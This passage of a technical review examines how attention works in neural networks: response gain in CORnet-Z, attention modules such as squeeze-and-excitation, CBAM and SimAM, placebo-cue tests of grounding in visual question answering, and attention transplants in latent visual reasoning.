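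Fox and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. AUC equals the probability that a random image with the target scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier can't raise its AUC just by answering yes more often, so AUC is a safer measure than the accuracy Lindsay and Miller reported in their experiments.

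To imitate the cue, they multiplied the brightness of the pixel in row r and column c by

$$g(r,c)=1+(\beta-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-r_0)^2+(c-c_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $(r_0,c_0)$ is the centre of the cued quadrant, β is the factor at that point, and σ is 56 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. With β = 4, the factor falls from 4 at the centre of the cued photograph to about 1.4 at the centres of the two adjacent ones.

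This fourfold response gain raised the median AUC across categories from 0.71 to 0.80, an improvement similar to the one the cue gave people. It also caused receptive fields in later layers to shift towards the cued location, shrink near it, expand near the edge of the amplified region, and become lopsided in their sensitivity. The shifts and size changes grew from layer to layer, while the response gain stayed about the same. In Lindsay and Miller's network, by contrast, the pattern imposed on the feature maps faded with depth. A likely reason is that each layer recombines the feature maps below it but leaves locations roughly in place.

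### A separate model for each change

Fox and colleagues then built four versions of the network, each imitating one effect of the Gaussian multiplication:

- **Shift.** They rewired the connections between the image and the first layer so that receptive fields in the last layer moved about as far as they had under response gain. For example, a unit at position (75, 75) might take over the activity of the unit at (65, 65).
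- **Structure.** They reweighted each unit's filter in favour of the side nearer the cued location, then rescaled the filter to keep the sum of its squared weights constant.
- **Shrinkage.** They moved the nine input locations of each last-layer unit closer together or further apart, depending on the unit's distance from the cued location.
- **Response gain alone.** They multiplied the whole cued quadrant by the average of the Gaussian factor, which comes to about 3.2 for a peak of 4. They also processed the four quadrants separately, so that a stronger multiplication could not move any receptive field across a border.

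These are the results for versions that imitate a fourfold response gain, with the structure change applied to all layers:

| Version | Median AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.71 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Gaussian response gain, with all its effects | 0.80 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Shift only | 0.71 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Structure only | 0.69 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Shrinkage only | 0.69 | 0.65–0.70 |
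| Response gain only | 0.78 | 0.76–0.83 |

Response gain alone recovers 0.07 of the 0.09 improvement, or 78 percent. Comparing the two versions category by category gives a median difference of only 0.01, which would put the recovered fraction nearer 90 percent. Processing the quadrants separately stops the photographs from mixing, but this probably contributed little to the improvement, because this version and the Gaussian one performed equally well with a factor of only 1.1.

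None of the three receptive-field changes improved performance, and stronger versions of two of them reduced it. When Fox and colleagues imitated an elevenfold response gain, the AUC fell to 0.66 for structure and 0.68 for shrinkage. They attribute such losses to the altered filters, which no longer matched the ones the network had learned. This weakens the negative results somewhat, because the damage could hide a small benefit. A control such as moving the receptive fields equally far in random directions would have helped. If random shifts had lowered the AUC more than shifts towards the target did, the direction of the shift would have had some value.

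### The propagated-gain test

In the second test, which avoids rewiring, Fox and colleagues measured how much of the original multiplication reached the last layer. At each of the 49 locations, they divided the standard deviation of the units' activity with attention by the standard deviation without it, then averaged this ratio over the feature maps. The result is a 7-by-7 map of factors, the propagated gain map.

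To test sufficiency, they multiplied the last layer of the network without attention by this map, leaving every receptive field in the four layers as it was. The median AUC rose to 0.79. To test necessity, they divided the last layer of the network with attention by the same map. This removed most of the amplification but kept the altered receptive fields, and the AUC fell to 0.72. The fraction recovered by adding the map and the fraction lost by removing it are

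$$\frac{0.79-0.71}{0.80-0.71}\approx 0.89,\qquad \frac{0.80-0.72}{0.80-0.71}\approx 0.89$$

Both fractions are approximate because a rounding error of 0.005 in a single AUC changes them by several percentage points. The category-by-category comparisons are slightly less favourable. Multiplying by the map left the network 0.02 below full attention, and dividing by it left the network 0.02 above no attention, so both fractions are about 78 percent.

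Fox and colleagues think the 0.02 remaining after division probably comes from the altered receptive fields, which would then account for about a fifth of the improvement. This is compatible with the failure of the three separate models, because the receptive-field changes might help only in combination with response gain. But the remaining 0.02 could also come from amplification that the division did not remove, since the map is an average over many images and feature maps.

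The results held without averaging across locations. A classifier that received all 49 locations separately improved from 0.68 to 0.78 with attention, and the multiplication and division tests gave similar results. Fox and colleagues also tried a task with no criterion, in which the network chose which of two grids contained the target category at a given location. Response gain was again both sufficient and necessary for the improvement.

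### Selecting the target from the distractors

A short calculation shows why amplifying one quadrant can help. Suppose that the target adds s to the evidence from its own quadrant, and that the evidence from each quadrant varies independently between images with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier adds up all four quadrants after attention has multiplied the cued one by g, its sensitivity is

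$$d'=\frac{g\,s}{\sqrt{g^2+3}}$$

The 3 under the root is the variance from the three distractors. Without attention, g is 1 and d′ is 0.5s. With g = 3.2, d′ is 0.88s. d′ can't exceed s, however large g becomes, because s is the sensitivity of a classifier that uses only the cued quadrant. Multiplying by g doesn't change that classifier's d′, since it scales the signal and its variation equally.

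Fox and colleagues tested this case in the network by setting the last layer to zero everywhere except in the 4-by-4 corner that covers the cued quadrant. This alone raised performance, and neither the fourfold response gain nor the propagated gain map improved it further. There was still room for improvement, because the AUC was 0.07 lower than for single full-size photographs. Response gain had therefore helped by reducing the influence of the distractors, without making the target easier to recognise.

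The same experiment is further evidence against the receptive-field explanation. In theory, moving more receptive fields into the target quadrant should give even a restricted classifier extra information. The fourfold response gain moved them there, but the classifier did not perform better.

However, the distinction between response gain and receptive-field changes depends on where one measures. Each of the 512 averages that reach the main classifier draws on the whole image. Multiplying the cued locations before averaging makes each average draw mainly on one quadrant, which shifts and shrinks its receptive field. The finding that receptive-field changes contribute little applies to the units inside the four layers.

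Suppressing irrelevant locations also helped a second model. *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (2024) describes a network that reconstructs its target object and uses the reconstruction to mask other parts of the image. Removing the masking lowered recognition accuracy by more than 6 percent.

### Differences from the brain

The fourfold response gain is much larger than the increases of 20 to 40 percent measured in monkeys' neurons. Fox and colleagues suggest that the brain could amplify a small initial difference through normalisation, in which strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. When they added such a step to the first layer, with activity raised to the power of 3.8, a factor of 1.1 became 1.37. The main experiments did not include this step, so they do not show that a realistic response gain would be enough.

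The network also has no random noise, so the same image always produces the same activity. In a brain, some noise enters after attention amplifies the signal, so amplification makes the signal larger relative to that noise. This could help even without distractors. *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025) also lists reduced noise shared between neurons among the known effects of attention. The CORnet-Z experiments could not test either possibility.

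The imitated receptive-field changes matched the originals only qualitatively. For example, the structure model produced smaller shifts than the Gaussian response gain did, and the shrinkage model applied the same change in all directions, although the real changes were often asymmetric. Larger shifts might have helped, as might the same shifts in a task that depends on judging exact positions. A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper by Fox and colleagues questioned whether averaging over locations was reasonable and asked for "substantial dampening" of the conclusions. The classifier with all 49 locations partly addresses that objection, but all the tests used one feed-forward network and two closely related tasks.

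### Later evidence

Later studies are relevant to parts of the claim but did not repeat the experiment. *How spatial attention alters visual cortical representation during target anticipation* (2025) found in human brain scans that attention shifted the positions to which parts of the visual cortex respond. It notes that multiplying a receptive field by an attentional gain field can explain such shifts, as in CORnet-Z. This supports response gain as the source of the shifts but does not show whether the shifts improve perception. For attention to objects, *Attention modulates human visual responses to objects by tuning sharpening* (2024) favours a different account. The enhancement it measured depended on the similarity between responses to the target and the distractor, whereas simple response gain would scale every response by the same factor.

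*Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening* (Griffith, Hess and McDermott, 2026) tested feature multiplication in hearing. Its networks heard a sample of one person's voice, then had to report a word that person spoke while others were talking. The sample determined the factors by which the networks multiplied their features at every stage. Across 200 conditions, these networks matched human performance better than networks with no built-in multiplication, or with multiplication only at the first stage or only near the last stage.

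The networks with only late multiplication did not benefit when the voices came from different directions. In CORnet-Z, late multiplication worked nearly as well as early multiplication, probably because the last layer still keeps the quadrants apart. The hearing networks have to work out direction from the sound, and units tuned to it were common in the early stages. Griffith and colleagues trained each design separately, so their comparison shows that built-in multiplication is useful but does not isolate its effect within one trained network. They also expect that a large enough network without built-in multiplication could learn to do equally well.

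A network can also benefit from a cue without any built-in response gain. *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, 2025) analysed 1.8 million units in networks trained to detect a tilted line on the left or right of an image. The cue was a box, which surrounded the line 80 percent of the time when the line was present. The networks detected the line better inside the box, and some of their units became tuned to the line and the box together. Other units combined evidence from both sides, and others responded to a line and box on one side and were inhibited by them on the other.

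Chapman and Denison attribute much of this benefit to learned associations that improve the decision, rather than to a change in how the network represents the line. They doubt that the same mechanisms explain attention in general, because people can follow a new instruction about where to look without training. But the experiment limits what we can conclude from the propagated-gain test. Response gain was necessary for the improvement in a network where the researchers had imposed it, but a network trained with cues can achieve a similar improvement by other means.

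## Attention modules added to convolutional networks

Lindsay and Miller, and later Fox and colleagues, chose the multipliers themselves and left every parameter of a trained network fixed. Designers of image networks more often insert a small attention module after a convolutional layer to compute the multipliers. They train the module and the network together, so the rest of the network adapts to the multiplication. Accuracy often rises by about a percentage point, and the usual explanation is that the module emphasizes important features.

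### Three ways to compute the multipliers

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced a module that gives each feature map one multiplier. The squeeze step averages each map over all its locations, which produces a list z with one number per map. The excitation step passes this list through two small fully connected layers:

$$s=\sigma\big(W_2\,\delta(W_1 z)\big),\qquad \tilde x_c=s_c\,u_c$$

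Here $u_c$ is feature map c, δ sets negative values to zero, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts each result into a number between 0 and 1. Each multiplier depends on the whole image, whereas a filter computes each output value from only a small patch. With this module in every block, the ImageNet error of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, fell from 24.80 to 23.29 percent.

*CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) introduces the convolutional block attention module, which computes the channel multipliers from each map's maximum as well as its average. A spatial step then takes the average and the maximum across all the maps at each location, and a seven-by-seven filter turns these two grids into one multiplier per location. In the paper's experiments, ResNet-50 had an error of 24.56 percent without a module, 23.14 percent with squeeze-and-excitation and 22.66 percent with CBAM.

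SimAM, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimAM*, has no parameters and gives every unit its own multiplier. It follows an idea from neuroscience that the most informative neurons are those that fire differently from their neighbours. For a unit with activation t, in a map with mean μ and variance v, the multiplier is

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{4(v+\lambda)}+\frac12\right)$$

where λ is a small constant. Ignoring λ, a unit at the mean gets a multiplier of 0.62, a unit one standard deviation away gets 0.68, and a unit two standard deviations away gets 0.82. The direction doesn't matter, so an unusually weak response keeps as much of its size as an unusually strong one.

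All three modules end in a sigmoid, so their multipliers never exceed 1. The modules can therefore emphasize a feature only by shrinking it less than the others.

### Evidence for the usual explanation

Hu and colleagues wrote that their module lets a network "selectively emphasise informative features and suppress less useful ones". *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, still describes channel attention in almost the same words.

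Woo and colleagues supported this explanation with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the image regions that favour a class. The marked regions covered the target object better in networks with CBAM than in networks with squeeze-and-excitation or no module. The researchers conjectured that the performance gain comes from accurate attention and less interference from clutter. But the networks were trained separately, and the marked regions might also cover objects better in a network that recognises them better for some other reason.

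Hu and colleagues ran a more informative control, in which they removed the averaging step. The module kept the same number of parameters but computed the multipliers at each location from that location alone. In these experiments, which used longer training, ResNet-50 had an error of 23.30 percent without the module, 22.93 percent with the version that had no averaging, and 22.28 percent with the full module. Extra parameters and local multiplication therefore accounted for 0.37 of the 1.02-point improvement, and the other 0.65 depended on information from the whole image. The control does not show whether the multipliers reflect each channel's importance.

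Hu and colleagues also recorded the multipliers. In early blocks they were nearly the same for images of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs, while in some later blocks they differed between classes. In one of the last blocks most were close to 1, which leaves the feature maps almost unchanged. Removing the modules from the final stage raised the top-5 error by less than 0.1 percentage points. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.

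### An early test of the explanation

Ye, He and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*, compared the multipliers of a squeeze-and-excitation network with two gradient-based measures of the same features' importance. For most of 10,000 test images, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.05, but the cosine similarity was above 0.7.

The two figures are compatible because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. The lists (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) rank their entries in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The multipliers are all positive. If the importance scores are also positive, a cosine similarity above 0.7 is no evidence that the two agree.

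A rank correlation near zero is still weaker evidence against the usual explanation than it seems. Doubling a filter's output and halving its multiplier gives the same result, so an important map can have a small multiplier simply because its filter has large weights. A fairer test would check, across many images, whether a single map's multiplier rises when that map matters more. Gradient-based importance scores are also only estimates, as the dispute over text classifiers showed.

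Ye and colleagues proposed a different explanation. A network built from convolutions and units that set negative values to zero is piecewise linear, meaning its output is made up of flat pieces joined at edges. A module that multiplies a feature map by a number computed from that same map adds curvature. They argued that this makes the learned function smoother and more stable near real images, similar to the effect of a regulariser, which is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

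They tested this on small networks with three convolutional layers. In one version they added the attention values to the feature maps instead of multiplying by them. In others they used mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
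| No module | 79.57% | 98.61% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 80.40% | 99.03% |
| The same module with addition | 79.66% | 98.69% |
| No module, with mixup | 80.34% | 99.02% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, with mixup | 80.45% | 99.09% |

On CIFAR-10, the module using addition instead of multiplication recovered only 0.09 of the 0.83-point improvement. With mixup, the module added only 0.11 points. Ye and colleagues concluded that multiplication is essential and that the module has much the same effect as mixup. They also found that networks with the module were less sensitive to small changes in their input. One of their two sensitivity measures fell from 974 to 236 on CIFAR-10.

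The differences are small, and each accuracy is a single figure with no spread across training runs. Yang and colleagues trained larger CIFAR-10 networks five times each and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.35 points. By that standard, the 0.83-point improvement is probably real, while the differences of 0.09 and 0.11 points are indistinguishable from zero. The CIFAR-10 accuracies in the paper's text, 79.89 percent for the module alone and 79.64 percent for the module with mixup, also differ from those in its table by nearly as much as the effect under study.

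Even a precise result from the addition test would not show which of the two explanations is right. Adding a number to a whole feature map shifts every location equally and cannot make the map's pattern stronger or weaker. Replacing multiplication with addition therefore removes both the emphasis on features and the curvature, so accuracy should fall under either explanation. The mixup result also has another possible cause. If a three-layer network cannot get far beyond 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, any two useful methods would appear to replace each other.

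Ye and colleagues modified wide residual networks to show that multiplication helps even without an attention module. Blocks in these networks normally add their input x to their output F(x), but the modified blocks multiplied the two instead. Accuracy rose from 77.78 to 78.35 percent on CIFAR-100 and by 0.05 to 0.27 percentage points on three other datasets. Networks with more than seven modified blocks were hard to train because their gradients grew too large. The experiment suggests that multiplication can be useful in shallow networks, but not that it is why attention modules work.

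### Multipliers that ignore the image

A later experiment kept the multipliers but made them independent of the image. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, observed that after training, each channel's multiplier is nearly the same for every image. They therefore trained modules that took a learned list of numbers as input instead of the squeezed feature maps. The multipliers were then constant after training, so the researchers folded them into the neighbouring layers. The finished network had the same structure and number of parameters as one trained without modules.

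On CIFAR-100, a 164-layer network reached 74.32 percent accuracy without a module, 75.29 with squeeze-and-excitation and 75.36 with constant multipliers. The constants recovered the whole improvement, which is a problem for the usual explanation because a constant cannot single out what matters in a particular image. It is equally a problem for Ye and colleagues' explanation, because multiplying by a constant leaves the network piecewise linear. A network without modules could have represented the same function, so the multipliers must have helped by changing which parameters training found.

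The result does not extend to every task or module. In object detection with a 101-layer network, constant multipliers raised average precision from 39.0 to 40.2, which is 80 percent of the improvement from squeeze-and-excitation, which reached 40.5. Hu and colleagues also recorded class-specific multipliers in some later blocks, which suggests that part of the effect depends on the image. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that spatial multipliers, such as those in CBAM, vary between images.

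Attention modules may help training partly by acting as regularisers, which is also a rival explanation for improvements in visual question answering. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) provide evidence that the modules also help in other ways. They trained a 200-layer network on ImageNet with several regularisers, including random image distortions and dropout, and reached 82.2 percent accuracy. Adding squeeze-and-excitation raised this to 82.9 percent. The regularisers did not include mixup, so this doesn't directly repeat the earlier test. But Woo and colleagues found that CBAM lowered the error on the ImageNet training images as well, whereas a regulariser normally makes the training data harder to fit. At least on large datasets, the modules seem to help networks fit the data.

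### Predicting the effect on the margin

None of these experiments traces what a module does to a particular decision. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, propose a way to do so. Let F be the activations that enter a module and W the multipliers. The module's output is W ⊙ F, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the change it makes is

$$\delta F=(W-\mathbf 1)\odot F$$

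The effect on the decision is the change in the margin M. Puhan and Priya identify the strongest competitor with the module bypassed, which means with all multipliers set to 1, and keep it fixed. The actual change is then

$$\Delta M=M(F+\delta F)-M(F)$$

This change can be predicted from the slope of the margin. As long as no later unit switches on or off, the rest of the network computes scores of the form AF + b, with a fixed matrix A and vector b. The scores then change by AδF. Subtracting the competitor's entry from that of the correct class gives

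$$\widehat{\Delta M}=d^{T}\delta F$$

where d is the gradient of the margin with respect to F. It resembles Lindsay and Miller's gradient values, but for a single image. The prediction is exact if no unit switches and approximate otherwise.

The Decision Alignment Score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\Psi=\frac{d^{T}\delta F}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert\delta F\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the module moves the activations in the direction that raises the margin fastest, 0 if the move is neutral and −1 if it goes in the opposite direction.

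Multiplying the activations F = (2, 1) by the multipliers W = (1.5, 0.5) changes them by (0.5 × 2, −0.5 × 1) = (1, −0.5). If the gradient of the margin is d = (0.4, 0.2), the predicted change in the margin is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The gradient and the activation change have lengths 0.447 and 1.118, whose product is 0.5, so the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. An image's margin would rise from −0.2 to 0.1, and the network would classify it correctly. Multipliers of 1.05 and 0.95 would give the same score but raise the margin by only 0.03, too little to correct the mistake.

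### A perfect prediction and a worse network

Puhan and Priya trained a ResNet-18, which has four stages, on CIFAR-100, along with eight versions that each had one module, SimAM or CBAM, in the last block of one stage. The network without a module reached 76.88 percent accuracy. For each version with a module, the table shows the correlation between predicted and actual margin changes across the test images, the average size of the prediction error, and the correlation between the alignment score and the actual margin change.

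| Module | Stage | Accuracy | Predicted and actual change | Average error | Score and actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAM | 1 | 77.99% | −0.16 | 21.67 | −0.14 |
| SimAM | 2 | 76.66% | 0.28 | 7.45 | 0.28 |
| SimAM | 3 | 77.01% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| SimAM | 4 | 76.39% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| CBAM | 1 | 76.73% | −0.04 | 11.16 | −0.03 |
| CBAM | 2 | 76.52% | 0.68 | 14.39 | 0.17 |
| CBAM | 3 | 76.52% | 0.77 | 5.32 | 0.72 |
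| CBAM | 4 | 76.45% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The most accurate network had SimAM in stage 1, where the prediction failed. With SimAM in stage 4, the prediction was almost perfect, but the network was less accurate than the one without an attention module.

One reason is that the correlation measures how predictable a module's effect is, regardless of whether the effect is good. A stage-4 module that lowered the margin of every image could also have a correlation of 1.00. Predictability depends mainly on how much of the network comes after the module. After the stage-4 module, the activations pass through only one nonlinear step before the readout, so a linear prediction is almost certain to be accurate. After the stage-1 module, most of the network remains, and SimAM's multiplication switched 36 percent of the later units on or off.

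The high correlations for the alignment score follow largely from the same fact. The predicted change is the score multiplied by the lengths of d and δF, so when the prediction is accurate, the score usually rises and falls with the actual change.

Puhan and Priya also put modules in every block of five kinds of network and bypassed only the last module. The correlation between prediction and outcome was at least 0.92 for nine of the ten combinations. SimAM improved accuracy most in ResNet-50, from 75.96 to 79.11 percent, but its correlation was lowest there, at 0.92. The other 15 modules in that network stayed active when the last was bypassed, and they may have produced most of the improvement.

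### Bypassing a module and training without it

The mismatch arises mainly because the margin changes and the accuracies come from different comparisons. The margin changes come from bypassing the module in a network whose other parameters have adapted to it. The 76.88 percent accuracy comes from a network that was trained without a module, so its parameters adapted to working without one.

A module that multiplied every activation by 0.65 would appear to affect a network's decisions even though it contributed nothing to accuracy. In these networks the modules sit directly before batch normalisation, whose rescaling would cancel the factor completely during training, so training with the module would produce the same network as training without it. At test time, however, batch normalisation uses the averages it stored during training. Bypassing the module would therefore make the activations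 about 54 percent larger than they were during training, and the margins would change, perhaps by a lot.

SimAM comes close to this case, because any unit within one standard deviation of its map's mean gets a multiplier between 0.62 and 0.68. Most of δF therefore comes from shrinking units in general, and only a small part comes from selecting among them. Comparing the module's multipliers with their average instead of with 1 could isolate the selection, for the same reason that mean ablation is often better than zero ablation.

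The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose F = (2, 1) and d = (0.4, 0.2), as before, but the multipliers are a more realistic (0.68, 0.62). Compared with bypassing the module, using it changes the activations by (−0.64, −0.38). The predicted margin change is −0.33 and the alignment score is −1.00, so the module looks as harmful as it could be. Compared with a constant multiplier of 0.65, the module changes the activations by (0.06, −0.03). The predicted margin change is then +0.018, and the alignment score is 0.6.

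The opposite error is also possible, because a module might help the layers before it learn better filters early in training and then become superfluous. Bypassing it in the finished network would then change nothing, even though a network trained without it would have been less accurate. The constant multipliers of Huang and colleagues are a real example of a module whose benefit remains after its removal, provided that the constants are first merged into the neighbouring layers.

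Puhan and Priya report only one training run for each version, so their accuracies should be read with caution. In Yang and colleagues' five-run experiments on CIFAR-100, standard deviations ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 points. The stage-4 SimAM network's 0.49-point deficit could easily be due to chance. The stage-1 network's 1.11-point advantage is more likely to be real, but it is the best of eight results, so chance may have inflated it.

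SimAM would allow a much better test because it has no parameters to learn. A researcher could remove it from the network trained with it, add it to the network trained without it, and measure accuracy in all four combinations, as in a mediation analysis. Puhan and Priya report accuracy only for the two networks as trained. The other two combinations would show how much of the 1.11-point gain comes from SimAM's multiplication and how much from what the other layers learned while training with it.

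## Image regions and answers in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), the answer often lies in one identifiable part of the image. To answer "What colour is the cap?", a model needs the pixels of the cap, which people can mark. Researchers can therefore compare the regions a model uses with those it should use, and test whether bringing the two closer together improves the answers. There is no equally obvious standard for judging the multipliers in an image classifier.

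### Training models on marked regions

A model can answer many questions without the image. If most bananas in the training questions are yellow, a model that always answers "yellow" when asked a banana's color will do well on such questions in any test with the same proportions. VQA-CPv2 rearranges a standard dataset, VQAv2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A model that relies on answer frequencies therefore scores badly.

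Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, tried to make models rely on the image instead. Both start from a trained model that receives the image as a set of regions, each with its own vector $v_i$. They measure how sensitive an answer a is to region i by adding up the gradient over the vector's components:

$$S(a,v_i)=\sum_k \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{i,k}}$$

HINT uses maps of how important each image region is, as judged by people. For every pair of regions, its loss penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to the region that people ranked lower. SCR only needs the regions to be divided into influential and non-influential ones. Its loss penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also penalises the model if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

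Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points, apparently because the models had learned to answer from the relevant regions. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that explanation with placebo cues. They kept both losses but changed the importance scores. In one version they subtracted each human score from 1, which made the irrelevant regions count as important. In another they drew the scores at random. These are average accuracies over five runs:

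| Training | VQA-CPv2, training set | VQA-CPv2, test set | VQAv2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| No cues, extra penalty on all answers | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

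With random cues, HINT kept 8.0 points of its 8.1-point gain and SCR kept all 9.0 points of its gain. Drawing new random scores in every pass through the training data worked just as well, so the gains did not depend on the models consistently favouring the same regions. None of the differences between human and placebo cues was statistically significant.

The human cues did have some effect on the models. HINT with human cues and its placebo versions were both right or both wrong on 90 to 92 percent of the test questions, while the placebo versions matched one another on 94 to 97 percent. This difference suggests that human cues changed which questions the model answered correctly without changing how many. Shrestha and colleagues instead emphasized the high overlap between the human-cue and placebo versions, which they took as a sign that all versions improve in much the same way.

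Human cues also made the answers somewhat better grounded, meaning more dependent on the relevant part of the image. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant ones. Models trained with human cues did better on this measure than those trained with placebo cues, but only 29.8 percent of HINT's correct answers and 19.8 percent of SCR's were properly grounded. The small improvement in grounding added nothing to accuracy, but the experiment cannot show what thorough grounding would have added, because neither method achieved it.

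The last row of the table tests a rival cause. All the methods lowered accuracy on the training set, and Shrestha and colleagues suspected that they worked by making the model forget the training set's answer frequencies. They therefore dropped the cues and added a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L=\text{BCE}(P,A)+\text{BCE}(P,\mathbf 0)$$

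BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. P is the list of predicted scores, and A is the list of correct ones. Applying this loss to a fixed 1 percent of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9 percent. On VQAv2, where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing, every method reduced accuracy, as one would expect if the models had lost useful information about those frequencies.

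However, how much a model forgot does not predict how much it improved. Training accuracy fell by 6 points with the cue-free penalty and by 14 with SCR using random cues, yet test accuracy rose by similar amounts, 8.8 and 9.0 points respectively. Forgetting is a plausible common cause, but a fall in training accuracy is only a crude measure of it.

### Tests that require the right region

A test can reward grounding only if ungrounded answers fail it. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether they do on VQA-CPv2 and three similar tests, using a measure that classifies each answer as well or badly grounded. Among the VQA-CPv2 questions with marked regions, about 72 percent of the correct answers from UpDn, the baseline model in the placebo experiments, were badly grounded. For LXMERT, a transformer, the share was about 78 percent. On the other three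 tests it was between 64 and 74 percent. Changing the answer frequencies had removed one shortcut but left others, so either grounding or accuracy could easily improve without the other.

Other studies had found that grounding predicts whether an answer is correct, and that grounding matters more on tests with changed answer frequencies than on ordinary ones. These findings are correlations, and a question that is easy to ground may also be easy to answer. Reich and Schultz instead built a test on which a model is unlikely to succeed without using the relevant object. Their models receive the image as a list of objects, each with a name, attributes and a location. For a question with the answer "cat", they kept the question's wording and edited the cat's entry so that the answer became "dog" or "bird".

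Four trained models answered 40 to 43 percent of the original questions correctly but only 14 to 21 percent of the edited ones. A rule-based system that looks up the relevant object scored 81 percent on the edited questions. The researchers retrained the four models with a method called Infusion, which corrects the training inputs so that they always accurately represent the objects a question asks about. Accuracy on the edited questions rose to between 59 and 64 percent, while accuracy on the original ones rose by less than 2 points. For UpDn, the share of edited questions with good grounding rose from 27 to 66 percent.

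This is much stronger evidence for grounding than VQA-CPv2 provides, but the benefit depends heavily on the test. The same training raised UpDn's score by 48 points on edited questions and by 1.6 on the originals. Infusion also changes the inputs rather than the attention. Unreliable object descriptions make other clues more useful to a model during training, and accurate descriptions remove that advantage. Correcting an equal number of irrelevant objects would be a suitable control.

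### Transplanting attention in latent visual reasoning

Most current systems for visual question answering are vision-language models, which convert an image into visual tokens and pass them to a language model along with the question. In latent visual reasoning, the model also generates a series of vectors before it answers. These latent vectors do not stand for words, and learned markers show where the series starts and ends. The method's designers usually describe the vectors as a kind of sketchpad that holds visual evidence.

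Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, found little support for that description in six versions of three such methods. Replacing the latent vectors with zeros, random numbers or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. They also examined the questions that a model answered correctly only with latent reasoning. In most versions of two of the methods, deleting everything between the markers preserved 78 to 100 percent of these correct answers.

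Another possible explanation is that latent reasoning helps by focusing the model on the right part of the image. In four of the six versions, the model's attention to the image was much more concentrated while it generated the latent vectors than while it wrote the answer.

To test this, Guo and colleagues took gained questions from V\*, a benchmark about small details in high-resolution photographs. They removed the latent vectors and markers and changed only how the answer tokens attended to the image, in the layers where the concentration had been greatest. The attention weight on image token i is

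$$\alpha_i=m\,p_i,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1$$

where m is the total attention to the image and p is its distribution over the image tokens. They held m fixed and replaced p. If m is 0.3 and half of the image attention goes to one token, that token gets a weight of 0.15 wherever it lies. This rules out the possibility that the model improves simply because it attends more to the image and less to the text.

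They tried three distributions. The first was the model's own pattern from the latent stage, the second was equally concentrated but at random locations, and the third, the oracle, covered the target object. The table gives the percentage of gained questions that each one recovered:

| Version | Questions | Own latent-time pattern | Random, equally sharp | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 |
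| MVH-RL | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 |

Without intervention the figure is zero, because the selection included only questions the model got wrong without latent reasoning. The interventions clearly change answers, and Guo and colleagues conclude that answer-time attention has a causal effect. The model's own pattern recovered only 3 to 6 points more than the random one, and all three confidence intervals for the difference include zero. The intervals are wide (−11 to +23 points for MVH-RL), so a modest advantage remains possible.

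However, zero is a lenient baseline. Chance on these multiple-choice questions is about 25 percent, and a model that switched at random from its wrong answer to one of the three other options would be right a third of the time. Random attention recovered between 33 and 42 percent, which is not much more. Applying the same interventions to questions the model already answers correctly would show how many correct answers become wrong. The sample sizes are also puzzling, since the paper elsewhere reports only 18, 7 and 48 gained V\* questions for these three versions.

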